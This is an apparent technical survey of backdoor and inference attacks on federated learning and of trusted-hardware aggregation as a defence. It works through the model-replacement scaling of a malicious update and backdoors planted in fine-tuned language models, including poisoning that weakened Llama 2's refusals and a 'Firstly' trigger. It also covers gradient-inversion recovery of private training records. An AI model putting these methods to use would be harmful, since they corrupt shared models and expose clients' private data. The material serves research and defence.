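# Trusted-hardware aggregation against backdoor and inference attacks in federated learning

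## How federated learning works and why the aggregator is exposed

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines these changes into a better shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph would make excellent training material, but much of it is private and there is a lot of it. Google later used the method to train next-word prediction for Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also mentions Apple's use of it for speech recognition in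 Siri, hospitals that train on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides these uses into two settings, cross-device and cross-silo. Cross-device training draws on a million to ten billion phones or similar devices, each of which will probably take part only once. Cross-silo training involves 2 to 100 organisations, most of which take part in every round. A single hostile participant could therefore do enormous harm in a group of ten hospitals but may have no effect among millions of phones.

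### One training round

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters. One network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits had 1,663,370 of them. Training adjusts the parameters over many rounds, each with the same steps.

The server first selects between 50 and 5,000 clients from those available. Phones are typically available only while they are charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends each selected client the current global model and a training program, which works through the client's own data in small batches. For each batch, the program computes the error in the model's predictions and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes through them in batches of ten takes 300 such steps before it sends anything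 back.

After training, the client subtracts the global model it started with from its trained model and uploads the difference, called its update. Some systems upload the whole local model instead. The server has the starting model, so it can compute either one from the other. Phones lose their connection or get unplugged, so the server is set up to handle 5% or more of the clients dropping out, and it may stop waiting for slow ones once enough have reported. It aggregates the updates it has, applies the result to the global model and sends out the revised model at the start of the next round. According to Avent and colleagues, training a cross-device model typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

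Clients train locally for many steps before reporting because communication is the scarce resource when clients are phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a method in which clients report after every step. Averaging the separately trained networks works because every client in a round starts from the same global model. In one experiment, McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two did better on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same parameters, but it was a bad model when they had started from different random ones.

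Not every current system divides the labour this way. In the system Daly and colleagues describe, now in production for Gboard, phones upload encrypted training data and all training happens on Google's servers, inside enclaves (hardware-isolated areas that the operator's own software cannot read). Avent and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, had strongly preferred sending updates to an enclave over sending raw examples, because less would leak if the hardware protection failed. In Meta's Papaya system, clients do send updates, and enclaves on Intel processors aggregate them. *FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023), which proposes screening for backdoors inside a programmable chip, also has clients train locally and upload the result.

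### Averaging the updates

The standard way to combine the clients' work is federated averaging. Write $w_t$ for the global model at round $t$, $w_{t+1}^k$ for the model that client $k$ ends up with, $n_k$ for the number of its training examples, and $n$ for the total over all clients in the round. The new global model is the average of the local models, weighted by the amount of data behind each:

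$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The weights add up to one, so the same rule also works on updates. With $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ for the update of client $k$,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this second form with equal weights and an added global learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each round.

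Suppose the model has just two parameters and currently stands at (1.0, 2.0). Three clients send the updates (0.2, −0.1), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.0, 0.6). If all three hold the same amount of data, the average is

$$\left(\frac{0.2+0.4+0.0}{3},\ \frac{-0.1+0.1+0.6}{3}\right) = (0.2,\ 0.2)$$

and the new global model is (1.2, 2.2). If the clients hold 100, 100 and 200 examples, the third counts for half and the average becomes (0.15, 0.30).

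The server cannot see the data, however, so it relies on each client to report how many examples it has. If the third client claims 1,800 examples, its weight rises to nine tenths and the average becomes (0.03, 0.54), close to what that client sent. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), the backdoor defence that Li and colleagues later moved onto a chip, gives every client the same weight for this reason. Equal weights are also the convention in much of the research on backdoors. They stop a client from gaining influence by overstating its data, but the third client could still send (0.0, 60.0) and shift the second parameter by 20, since a plain average puts no limit on the length of an update.

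It would also be hard to tell by eye that something was wrong. Clients' data vary because people type different things and hospitals see different patients, so honest updates also point in different directions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the local models as overfitted, inaccurate and far apart until averaging balances them out.

### Two adversaries

In plain averaging, the server combines clients' updates without checking them, so an attacker who controls a client can submit a malicious one. The server also holds every client's update, so an attacker who controls the server can exploit that access.

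A client-side adversary controls some of the participants, for instance phones infected with malware. It can choose the training data on those devices, train however it likes, edit the resulting parameters before upload and change its approach from round to round. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that it knows exactly how the server aggregates, including any defence. It does not control the server or honest clients, and Li and colleagues assume that it does not know the honest clients' data or models either.

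Both papers assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, $n_A < n/2$, because a rule that detects outliers needs an honest majority to compare them with. Where the server samples clients for each round, the majority must hold within the sample. If a tenth of all phones are malicious, a random sample of 50 will almost never include 25 of them. However, the server draws the sample, so a malicious server could choose one that breaks the assumption.

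What such clients want from their poisoned updates can differ. In an untargeted attack the aim is to ruin the model, so that its accuracy falls across the board or training never settles. In a backdoor attack the model goes on working, except on inputs that carry a trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture. The trigger can also be a natural feature, so that the model misreads every green car and the attacker never has to touch an image. Nguyen and colleagues put the goal formally. Let $f(G,x)$ be the prediction of the clean model $G$ on input $x$, $G'$ the backdoored model, $I_A$ the set of inputs with the trigger and $c'$ the wrong answer that the attacker has chosen:

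$$f(G',x) = \begin{cases} c' \neq f(G,x) & \text{if } x \in I_A \\ f(G,x) & \text{if } x \notin I_A \end{cases}$$

The second line makes a backdoor hard to catch, because a model that satisfies it passes any test that doesn't contain the trigger. An accuracy test is more useful against untargeted attacks, since it can measure some of the damage they do. Nguyen and colleagues set these attacks aside because they think a server can defeat them by testing the accuracy of the models it receives. That may be too optimistic, since Avent and colleagues cite work in which several robust aggregation rules did little against poisoned updates. The distinction between backdoors and untargeted attacks isn't always sharp, since a trigger that occurs in every test image amounts to an untargeted attack, whether or not the attacker intended it.

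The adversary on the server side is the operator, meaning the company that runs the server, a rogue administrator, or an intruder who has taken over its operating system. An honest-but-curious operator follows the protocol but studies the messages it receives to learn about the clients' data. A malicious operator may also depart from the protocol, for example by manipulating the selection of clients, altering their updates, or inserting a backdoor itself (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *DIST-FL*). Keeping the updates secret is enough to defend against an honest-but-curious operator, but a defence against a malicious one must also guarantee that the server runs the aggregation it claims to run.

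Li and colleagues assume a malicious operator who has full software-level access to the server, controls a few clients and may deviate from the aggregation in any way. They exclude denial of service, because clients would notice it, and physical attacks on the hardware. They also consider leakage only from individual updates, reasoning that nobody can trace what the combined model reveals back to a particular client. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a Google proposal for enclave-based processing, takes the stricter view that even aggregated updates can encode one person's data unless the training algorithm is differentially private, meaning that added noise limits how much any individual can affect the result. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, treats clients who follow the protocol but try to reconstruct their peers' data as a separate threat.

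### The case for trusted-hardware aggregation

The obvious defenses against the two adversaries conflict. The server has to examine each client's update to catch poisoned ones, but protecting clients' privacy means preventing it from doing so. Li and colleagues call this a dilemma and propose having protected hardware examine the updates instead. Their argument has seven premises and depends on all of them. For example, if updates revealed nothing private, the operator could inspect them directly, and if cryptography could screen them quickly, there would be no need to trust a chip.

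1. Individual updates reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues already gave an example in a footnote: in a simple text model with one input per word, the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the user typed.

2. A few clients can plant a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report doing it with a single client in a single round, so an operator cannot rely on the honest majority to drown out the attack.

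3. Finding poisoned updates requires looking at individual updates. Secure aggregation, the usual cryptographic protection, shows the server the sum of the updates and nothing else, and a sum does not show which client contributed what.

4. Cryptography that allows the inspection to happen unseen is too slow. Multi-party computation lets several servers jointly run a screening rule on updates that none of them can read. For 50 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, Li and colleagues put the cost of FLAME at 766.1 seconds with this protection and 2.6 seconds without. The servers' operators must also not collude.

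5. An enclave lets attested code inspect what the operator cannot read. Clients first check a signed hardware statement of which program the enclave has loaded, then encrypt their updates so that only that program can open them. The operator can neither look inside nor change what the program does.

6. The rule that the enclave runs removes backdoors. FLAME discards updates whose direction sets them apart from the majority, scales down those that are unusually long, and adds random noise to the average to wipe out what is left of the attack. Nguyen and colleagues report that this eliminates backdoors at a negligible cost in ordinary accuracy.

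7. An FPGA makes this fast enough. Comparing every update with every other is heavy work for an ordinary processor enclave. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, so the comparisons can run on hardware laid out for them, and Li and colleagues report about 1.5 seconds for the same 50 models.

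## How a few clients plant a backdoor in the shared model

A backdoor has to survive being averaged with honest clients' updates. In a round of ten, one malicious client supplies a tenth of the new global model, while the nine honest clients pull it towards correct answers. The case for trusted-hardware aggregation rests on the assumption that a few malicious clients can still plant a backdoor.

Researchers measure success as the share of trigger-bearing inputs that get the attacker's answer. With the same symbols as in the definition of a backdoor, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, define it as

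$$\text{success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in I_A : f(G',x) = c'\}|}{|I_A|}$$

### Poisoned data and poisoned models

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples. It can label pictures of a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, for instance, or add a small pixel pattern to some images and mislabel them. The client's software then trains as usual and computes a correct update from bad data. The attacker doesn't have to break into the device, but it must choose how many examples to poison. The backdoor is weak if there are too few, and the update starts to look unusual if there are too many.

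Model poisoning requires control of the client itself. The attacker can train for longer, change the learning rate, add a second training goal or write its own numbers into the update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the extra freedom with the function $\max(x,y)$. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, but a client that writes its own update can send a gradient of 50, which no training example could produce.

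### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that poisoned data alone worked badly against federated averaging, because honest updates cancelled most of the malicious contribution and the backdoor soon faded. In their alternative, model replacement, the attacker offsets the averaging by scaling up the malicious update before sending it.

Suppose $n$ clients with equal weights take part in a round, and client $a$ is malicious. The server computes

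$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\Delta_a + \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k\Big)$$

The attacker has already trained a model $X$ that does the ordinary task well and contains the backdoor. It wants $w_{t+1}$ to equal $X$. Solving for its own update gives

$$\Delta_a = n(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k$$

The attacker cannot see the honest updates. Late in training, however, the global model has already picked up what the clients' data have in common, and the remaining updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data. They point in different directions and their sum is close to zero, which leaves

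$$\Delta_a \approx n(X - w_t)$$

Suppose $n = 10$, the global model is at (1.0, 2.0), and an attacker wants to move it to (1.1, 1.8). The difference is (0.1, −0.2), so the attacker sends ten times that, (1.0, −2.0). If the nine honest updates add up to (0.05, −0.03), the average of all ten is (0.105, −0.203) and the new global model is (1.105, 1.797), almost exactly what the attacker wanted. If the attacker had sent the unscaled difference, the model would have moved only to (1.015, 1.977).

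In the general version of the averaging rule, $n$ counts every client in the system and the server multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta/n$, where $\eta$ is the global learning rate. The attacker therefore scales its update by $n/\eta$, which can differ from the number of clients in the round. The factor was about 100 in both of the tasks that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried, although the image task had only ten clients in each round. An attacker who knows neither $n$ nor $\eta$ can raise the factor from round to round and check whether the backdoor works.

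The experiments in "How To Backdoor Federated Learning" date from 2018 and used small models. For the image task, CIFAR-10 was divided among 100 clients, and the attacker tried to make the model label certain cars as birds: green ones, ones with racing stripes, or ones in front of a striped wall. For word prediction, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 in each round, and the attacker tried to make the model complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

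With model replacement, a single malicious client in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting ordinary accuracy. Poisoned data alone failed under the same conditions. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well on images as data poisoning with 20%. On word prediction, 0.01% of the clients, or 8 of about 80,000, were enough for an average success rate of 50%. The paper is inconsistent about how many clients data poisoning needed for the same result. Its introduction gives 400, or 0.5%, which is fifty times as many as model replacement needed, while its results section gives 2.5%.

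The image experiments favoured the attacker in one respect. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars. The researchers gave 27 to the attacker and kept three for measuring the backdoor, so no honest client had a correctly labelled green car that might counteract it. They note that a backdoor fades faster when honest clients hold similar pictures.

### Angle and length

An update is a list of numbers, or vector, with a direction and a length. Nguyen and colleagues group poisoned models by how they differ from honest ones in these two properties.

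Suppose the honest updates scatter around (0.3, 0.1). A client that trains heavily on poisoned data might send (−0.1, 0.3), which has the same length but points at a right angle to the rest. Model replacement might produce (3.0, 1.2), which points almost the same way as the honest updates but is ten times as long. An attacker can also send something like (0.28, 0.16), which has an ordinary length and direction. To do this, it keeps its update close to an honest one during training or scales the result down afterward. It can estimate what an honest update looks like by training a model on the clean data of the devices it controls.

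A poisoned update that stays close to the average is the hardest to spot because honest clients' updates also vary. A hospital with unusual patients may send an update further from the average than the poisoned one, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attacker would also reject the hospital's update. However, staying close to the average reduces the attacker's effect on the global model, so the attack generally needs more clients or more rounds.

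*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, tested the effect of capping the length of clients' updates. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the clients malicious, a scaled attack in a single round succeeded 99.4% of the time against plain averaging and never when the server applied the cap. Against unscaled poisoned updates sent over 300 rounds, the same cap lowered the success rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

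### Triggers split among clients

In a distributed backdoor attack, several malicious clients each train on one piece of the trigger, such as one of four short bars in the corner of an image. The attacker later shows the finished model all four bars together. The original proposal claimed that this was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than having one client train on the whole trigger. The attack has since become a standard test for defences.

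The comparison behind that claim was between four attackers and one. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed nineteen studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a complete one delivered by the same number of clients. They then made that comparison, with up to four malicious clients out of 100 in the main part of the experiment. Going from one client with the full trigger to several with the full trigger raised the attack's success rate in every run, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Splitting the trigger among the same clients changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. In a repeat of the original set-up, where attackers inject scaled updates one after another, a single client that injected four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four clients.

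Splitting the trigger helped when the pieces were far apart, in the four corners of the image. With the original compact layout, it did not help on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor decayed faster.

Dao and colleagues found that split triggers were even weaker when the server chose clients at random. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters divided by writer, the split trigger worked 0.2% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the whole trigger. The original experiments had put every attacker in the same rounds, which an attacker on real phones could not arrange.

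Splitting the trigger also changes what the model learns. Lian and colleagues found that models trained on pieces of the trigger responded to their best single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the full trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the full trigger. The attack had planted several partly working triggers, and a defence that removes the complete pattern may leave some of them active. Lian and colleagues checked fifteen papers that use this attack as a benchmark, and none had tested whether partial triggers stayed active.

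### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

A malicious phone may take part in only one round, so its backdoor has to survive later training by honest phones. The backdoor fades if updates from later rounds overwrite the parameters that hold it.

In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the parameters described individual words, and a client changed only those for words in its own data. Few honest clients changed the parameters for a rare trigger phrase, so its backdoor lasted longer than one triggered by a common phrase. Even a poor backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early soon vanished, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last, because by then the honest updates mostly cancelled each other out.

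Some attacks, such as Neurotoxin, build on this by confining the malicious changes to parameters that honest clients hardly move. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's benefit depended on the malicious clients sharing one dataset. When their data differed, the clients chose different parameters, which together included more of those that honest training overwrites.

The same benchmark measures how long a backdoor's success rate stays above 50% in the 300 rounds after an attack. An ordinary pixel pattern lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 but only 48 on FEMNIST. Triggers that the attacker had optimised against the global model lasted longer, and one, called IBA, still worked at the end on both datasets. These results overstate the effect of the poisoning, however, because optimised triggers partly exploit weaknesses the model already has. Such triggers fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of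 the time before any poisoning began.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on settings the attacker doesn't control. A high learning rate at the server makes a backdoor take hold faster and fade faster once the attack stops, and *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) likewise finds that a higher learning rate at the honest clients makes a backdoor easier to unlearn. Claims of persistence need some care, because twelve of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed never measured the backdoor's success over a stretch of purely honest rounds.

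### Fine-tuning language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to adapt an existing language model. The clients usually train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, a method called LoRA. In a Llama 2 model with 6.7 billion parameters, the added set can be about 17 million.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five backdoors on three models of about seven billion parameters, with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. Under plain averaging, a backdoor meant to make Llama 2 respond with negative sentiment worked on 44% to 92% of prompts with the trigger and at most 3% of those without it. On Mistral, it worked on 7% to 38% of prompts with the trigger. Screening with FLAME made little difference on Llama 2. The jailbreak results are harder to read as backdoors because Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 43% to 57% of requests with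 the trigger, but also to 40% to 47% without it. The poisoning seems to have weakened the model's refusals in general.

An attacker may not need to control any clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) considers honest clients who unknowingly train on poisoned examples from public or crowd-sourced datasets, which they say an adversary can contaminate for $100 or less. One of their triggers was the word "Firstly". In tests with ten clients, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when a tenth of one client's data was poisoned, and more than 60% of the time when a tenth was poisoned at each of four clients. When the poisoned examples were spread evenly over all ten clients, poisoning 2% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed more than 70% of the time.

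Screening rules rely on an honest majority of clients. This route can break that assumption because a popular dataset can reach more than half of the clients without the attacker controlling any of them. In the same experiments, two filters kept the attack's success rate near zero when a minority of clients were affected, but failed once a majority were.

### How many clients an attacker could control

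Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, object that research on poisoning assumes far too many malicious clients. Papers on attacks often assume that up to 25% of clients are malicious, and papers on defences assume up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. They consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device used. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and gain full control of them, or rent or build a botnet, then evade malware detection and update the malicious code as the app changes. Anyone able to do this could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server as well.

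Later papers still mostly assume a high share of malicious clients. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) allows up to 8 of 20 clients (40%) to be malicious, and Dao and colleagues, who set out to be realistic, assume 10%. Even the single attacker in *DOPA* (2025) makes up 1% of clients, the lowest nonzero share possible in its simulation of 100.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so the small accuracy losses they measured are weak evidence about backdoors, which leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. Some of the losses were also not small. With 0.01% of clients malicious, model poisoning lowered accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 73.4% under plain averaging. The word-prediction backdoor of 2018 also worked with 0.01% of the clients, the share they call realistic. At that share, if the server picks 100 clients per round, it will pick a malicious one about once every hundred rounds,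 or about a hundred times in a long training run. Model replacement can succeed with only one of those selections if it comes at a good moment.

Fake clients might also be cheaper than hacked phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates that controlling 5% of a population of roughly 3,500 clients costs $179 with fake clients and $17,000 with compromised ones, although the compromised ones did about twice as much damage. Both *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) and *CARVY-FL* (2026) allow for fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude them, arguing that a company that cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning.

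The objection still applies to phones. A tiny share of clients succeeds by sending very long updates, which a simple cap on length can shorten. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic in practice because it assumes a stronger attacker. Updates of ordinary length avoid the cap but require more malicious clients. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined clipping with added noise, the attack remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round, a share they considered plausible. Lian and colleagues trained 60 models using plain averaging, with 4 of 100 clients sending unscaled malicious updates. The full trigger reached a success rate of at least 80% in 57 of those models. None of these studies shows an unscaled backdoor working when only 0.01% of clients are malicious.

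In a federation of ten hospitals, one malicious member is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely there too, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards make an attack less likely but don't reduce what a compromised member could do. The premise that a few clients can plant a backdoor therefore holds for plain averaging and is most worrying in small federations. The evidence is much weaker for a phone keyboard whose server already caps the length of updates.

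### Why encryption does not stop it

In all of these attacks, the malicious client is a registered participant, so it can encrypt its update with the right key and pass every identity check without breaking any cryptography. Secure aggregation will add its update to the sum, and an enclave that runs plain averaging will decrypt the update and average it with the others.

Remote attestation can expose an operator who has swapped in a different aggregation program. This matters because an aggregator can plant backdoors itself, as *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes for question-answering models. But attesting the server reveals nothing about the data or training behind a client's update, unless the clients also attest their training. Rieger and colleagues assume enclaves on both the server and the clients and use them to keep the local models confidential. They still had to design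 a separate algorithm to detect the poisoned models.

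## What the server can learn from a client's update

Under plain federated averaging, the server's operator receives every client's update in readable form and already has the global model the client started from. The first premise in the case for trusted hardware is that these two things are enough to expose private data, even if the operator does not tamper with training.

### Three kinds of inference attack

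Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the client's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on heart-failure patients, anyone in the data has heart failure. Property inference is an attempt to learn something about the client's data as a whole, such as which categories occur in it. Reconstruction is an attempt to recover the records themselves, such as a photograph or the words of an email. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls reconstruction the most powerful of the three, and most of the recent experiments concern it.

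An attack can reveal which categories of data a client holds without recovering any record. In *OLIVE*, Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022) had clients upload only the 1.25% of parameters with the largest changes, a common way to save bandwidth. Each client held small images from two of the 100 categories in the CIFAR-100 dataset. The attack used only the positions of the uploaded parameters, which an operator might learn by watching an enclave's memory accesses. It identified the clients' categories with about 90% accuracy or better, but had to be trained on sample images from all the categories. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* that categories can be private too, for instance when they record what someone bought.

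### Recovering a record by division

If a client takes a single training step, its update is the gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives how much the model's error, or loss, changes when that parameter increases slightly. In some layers, the gradient contains the training record in a form that is easy to recover.

A linear layer consists of neurons that multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and add a constant called the bias. For neuron $i$ with inputs $x_j$,

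$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

Write $L$ for the loss and $\delta_i = \partial L/\partial y_i$ for the error at the neuron's output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i$$

The weight gradient is the error times the input, and the bias gradient is the error alone. Dividing one by the other returns the input, provided the error isn't zero:

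$$x_j = \frac{\partial L/\partial W_{ij}}{\partial L/\partial b_i}$$

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and a bias of 0. The client trains on one record, (4, 7), for which the right output is 1. The neuron outputs 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8. If the loss is half the squared difference, the error is 0.8, the weight gradients are 3.2 and 5.6, and the bias gradient is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the client sends −0.32 and −0.56 for the weights and −0.08 for the bias. The server divides each weight update by the bias update and recovers the record, (4, 7). It doesn't need the learning rate, which cancels out.

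If the client averages the gradient over two records, the division returns a blend of them. Suppose the second record is (2, 1), with a correct output of 0. The neuron outputs 0.4 for it, so the error is 0.4. The averaged weight gradients are 2.0 and 3.0 and the averaged bias gradient is 0.6, so the division returns (3.33, 5). The first record counts double in this blend because its error was twice as large.

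The result is worse if the client takes a separate step on each record. The first step changes the weights to −0.22 and −0.36 and the bias to −0.08, so the model's output and error on the second record are both −0.88. The two steps together change the weights by −0.144 and −0.472 and the bias by 0.008. The server's division gives (−18, −59), which resembles neither record, because the second error came from an intermediate model that the server never received and the two changes to the bias almost cancelled.

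A layer has many neurons, and common activation functions switch a neuron off for some inputs. If only one record in a batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns the record exactly. This works only for the first layer of the network, since a later layer would yield intermediate values instead of the record.

### Recovering a record by search

Many image networks begin with other kinds of layer, so attackers usually search for the record instead. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient that this fake image would have produced on the global model, and compares it with the client's gradient. It then adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, with $x^*$ and $y^*$ for the real image and its label, the attacker looks for

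$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\; D\big(\nabla L(x,y^*),\,\nabla L(x^*,y^*)\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $D$ is a distance, often the cosine distance, and $R$ penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too sharply.

The attacker usually finds the label first. In a typical classifier, the last layer's bias gradient for each category is the predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct category. If the model gives three categories probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The attacker can therefore identify the label by finding the only negative gradient.

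Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, 2025) trace gradient inversion to a 2019 attack on simple networks such as LeNet and say that its core has hardly changed. Researchers soon questioned how realistic it was. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, 2021) found that some attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, 2022) judged the existing attacks impractical against clients that update batch-normalisation statistics, which are running averages that many image networks keep. They then built an attack that worked in that setting.

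### How well image reconstruction works

The local training used in federated averaging makes it much harder to reconstruct a client's data from its update. Du and colleagues measured reconstructions of four CIFAR-10 images with LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference where 0 means identical. They consider an image unrecognisable above 0.1. The score was 0.019 when the client took one training step, 0.123 after two steps and 0.252 after eight. A client in ordinary federated averaging may take hundreds of steps.

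More data per step has a similar effect. With one step on a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, Du and colleagues found that attacks did well on images below 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and struggled beyond that. They also proved that exact recovery is impossible once the batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, because some other batch then produces the same gradient. This limit is too high to be reassuring, since the digit-recognition network of McMahan and colleagues, which takes images of 784 pixels, would reach it only at 2,122 images. In practice the attacks fail far sooner, and their reconstructions tend to lose the most important details, such as the time on a clock whose outline was still visible.

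Guo and colleagues found that the content of the batch also affects how well images can be reconstructed. They scored reconstructions of four CIFAR-10 images by structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical. The score fell from 0.74 when the images all had different labels to 0.41 when they all had the same label, since images of the same kind produce similar gradients. Attacks were also less successful on trained models than on untrained ones, and on larger networks than on smaller ones. For example, a single image was harder to recover from the gradients of a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from those of a ResNet-18.

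Both groups conclude that federated averaging has some built-in resistance to an honest-but-curious server. Part of this resistance may depend on the server not knowing the client's training settings. When clients made five passes over CIFAR-100 images in batches of 16, Guo and colleagues got an SSIM of 0.13 by treating the update as a single gradient, but 0.53 by simulating the client's training with the right settings. Du and colleagues say that a server typically lacks these settings, but in cross-device training the server sends out the training program, so it would know most of them. In Du and colleagues' test with ten small batches, knowing the batch size made almost no difference (LPIPS of 0.143 with it and 0.145 without).

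Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker nearly every advantage: one image, one training step and a known label. They tested five modern networks on ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture, with an SSIM of 0.387. The ConvNeXt-T reconstruction scored 0.343 but showed no discernible object, so they also judged the results by eye. With a second image in the batch, the Swin-T reconstruction was only noise. Three object detectors also resisted reconstruction when clients trained them in the normal way.

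These results are limited in scope. Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have a generator or other model trained on similar pictures, which can make reconstruction considerably stronger. They also found that small design choices mattered. Attacks on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images succeeded against one version of ResNet-18 but failed against another that differed only in the order of operations within each block. They warn that common medical-imaging networks resemble the ones they found vulnerable, since they are small and work on low-resolution images. A hospital also takes part in most rounds with much the same records, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that attacks have expanded to exploit leakage accumulated over several rounds.

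Sweden's privacy authority reviewed a pilot project in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. It concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that an attack of this kind could expose, and the project went no further. Valadi and colleagues cite the case as a warning against poorly founded risk assessments, whether they overstate or understate the risk. They acknowledge that their findings on images may not carry over to tabular patient data like the project's.

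### Text and language models

Text looks like a harder target than images, because a token (a word or part of a word) is either right or wrong and cannot be adjusted gradually, whereas a slightly wrong pixel hardly matters. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) explains that early attacks therefore searched over embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens, and then picked the nearest real tokens. Du and colleagues considered the threat to language models limited, but *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that researchers had underestimated it.

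A fixed vocabulary also helps the attacker, who can test every token in it. An attack called DAGER checks whether each token's embedding lies in the space spanned by the gradient of the first attention layer. The embeddings of tokens in the batch lie in that space because the gradient is built from them. If embeddings had three dimensions and the batch contained two tokens, the gradient would span a plane, and few other tokens' embeddings would lie in it. With three tokens, the gradient would span the full space and every token would pass the test. The attack therefore fails when the number of tokens in the batch approaches the model's hidden dimension, which is 768 in the small language model Pythia-160M.

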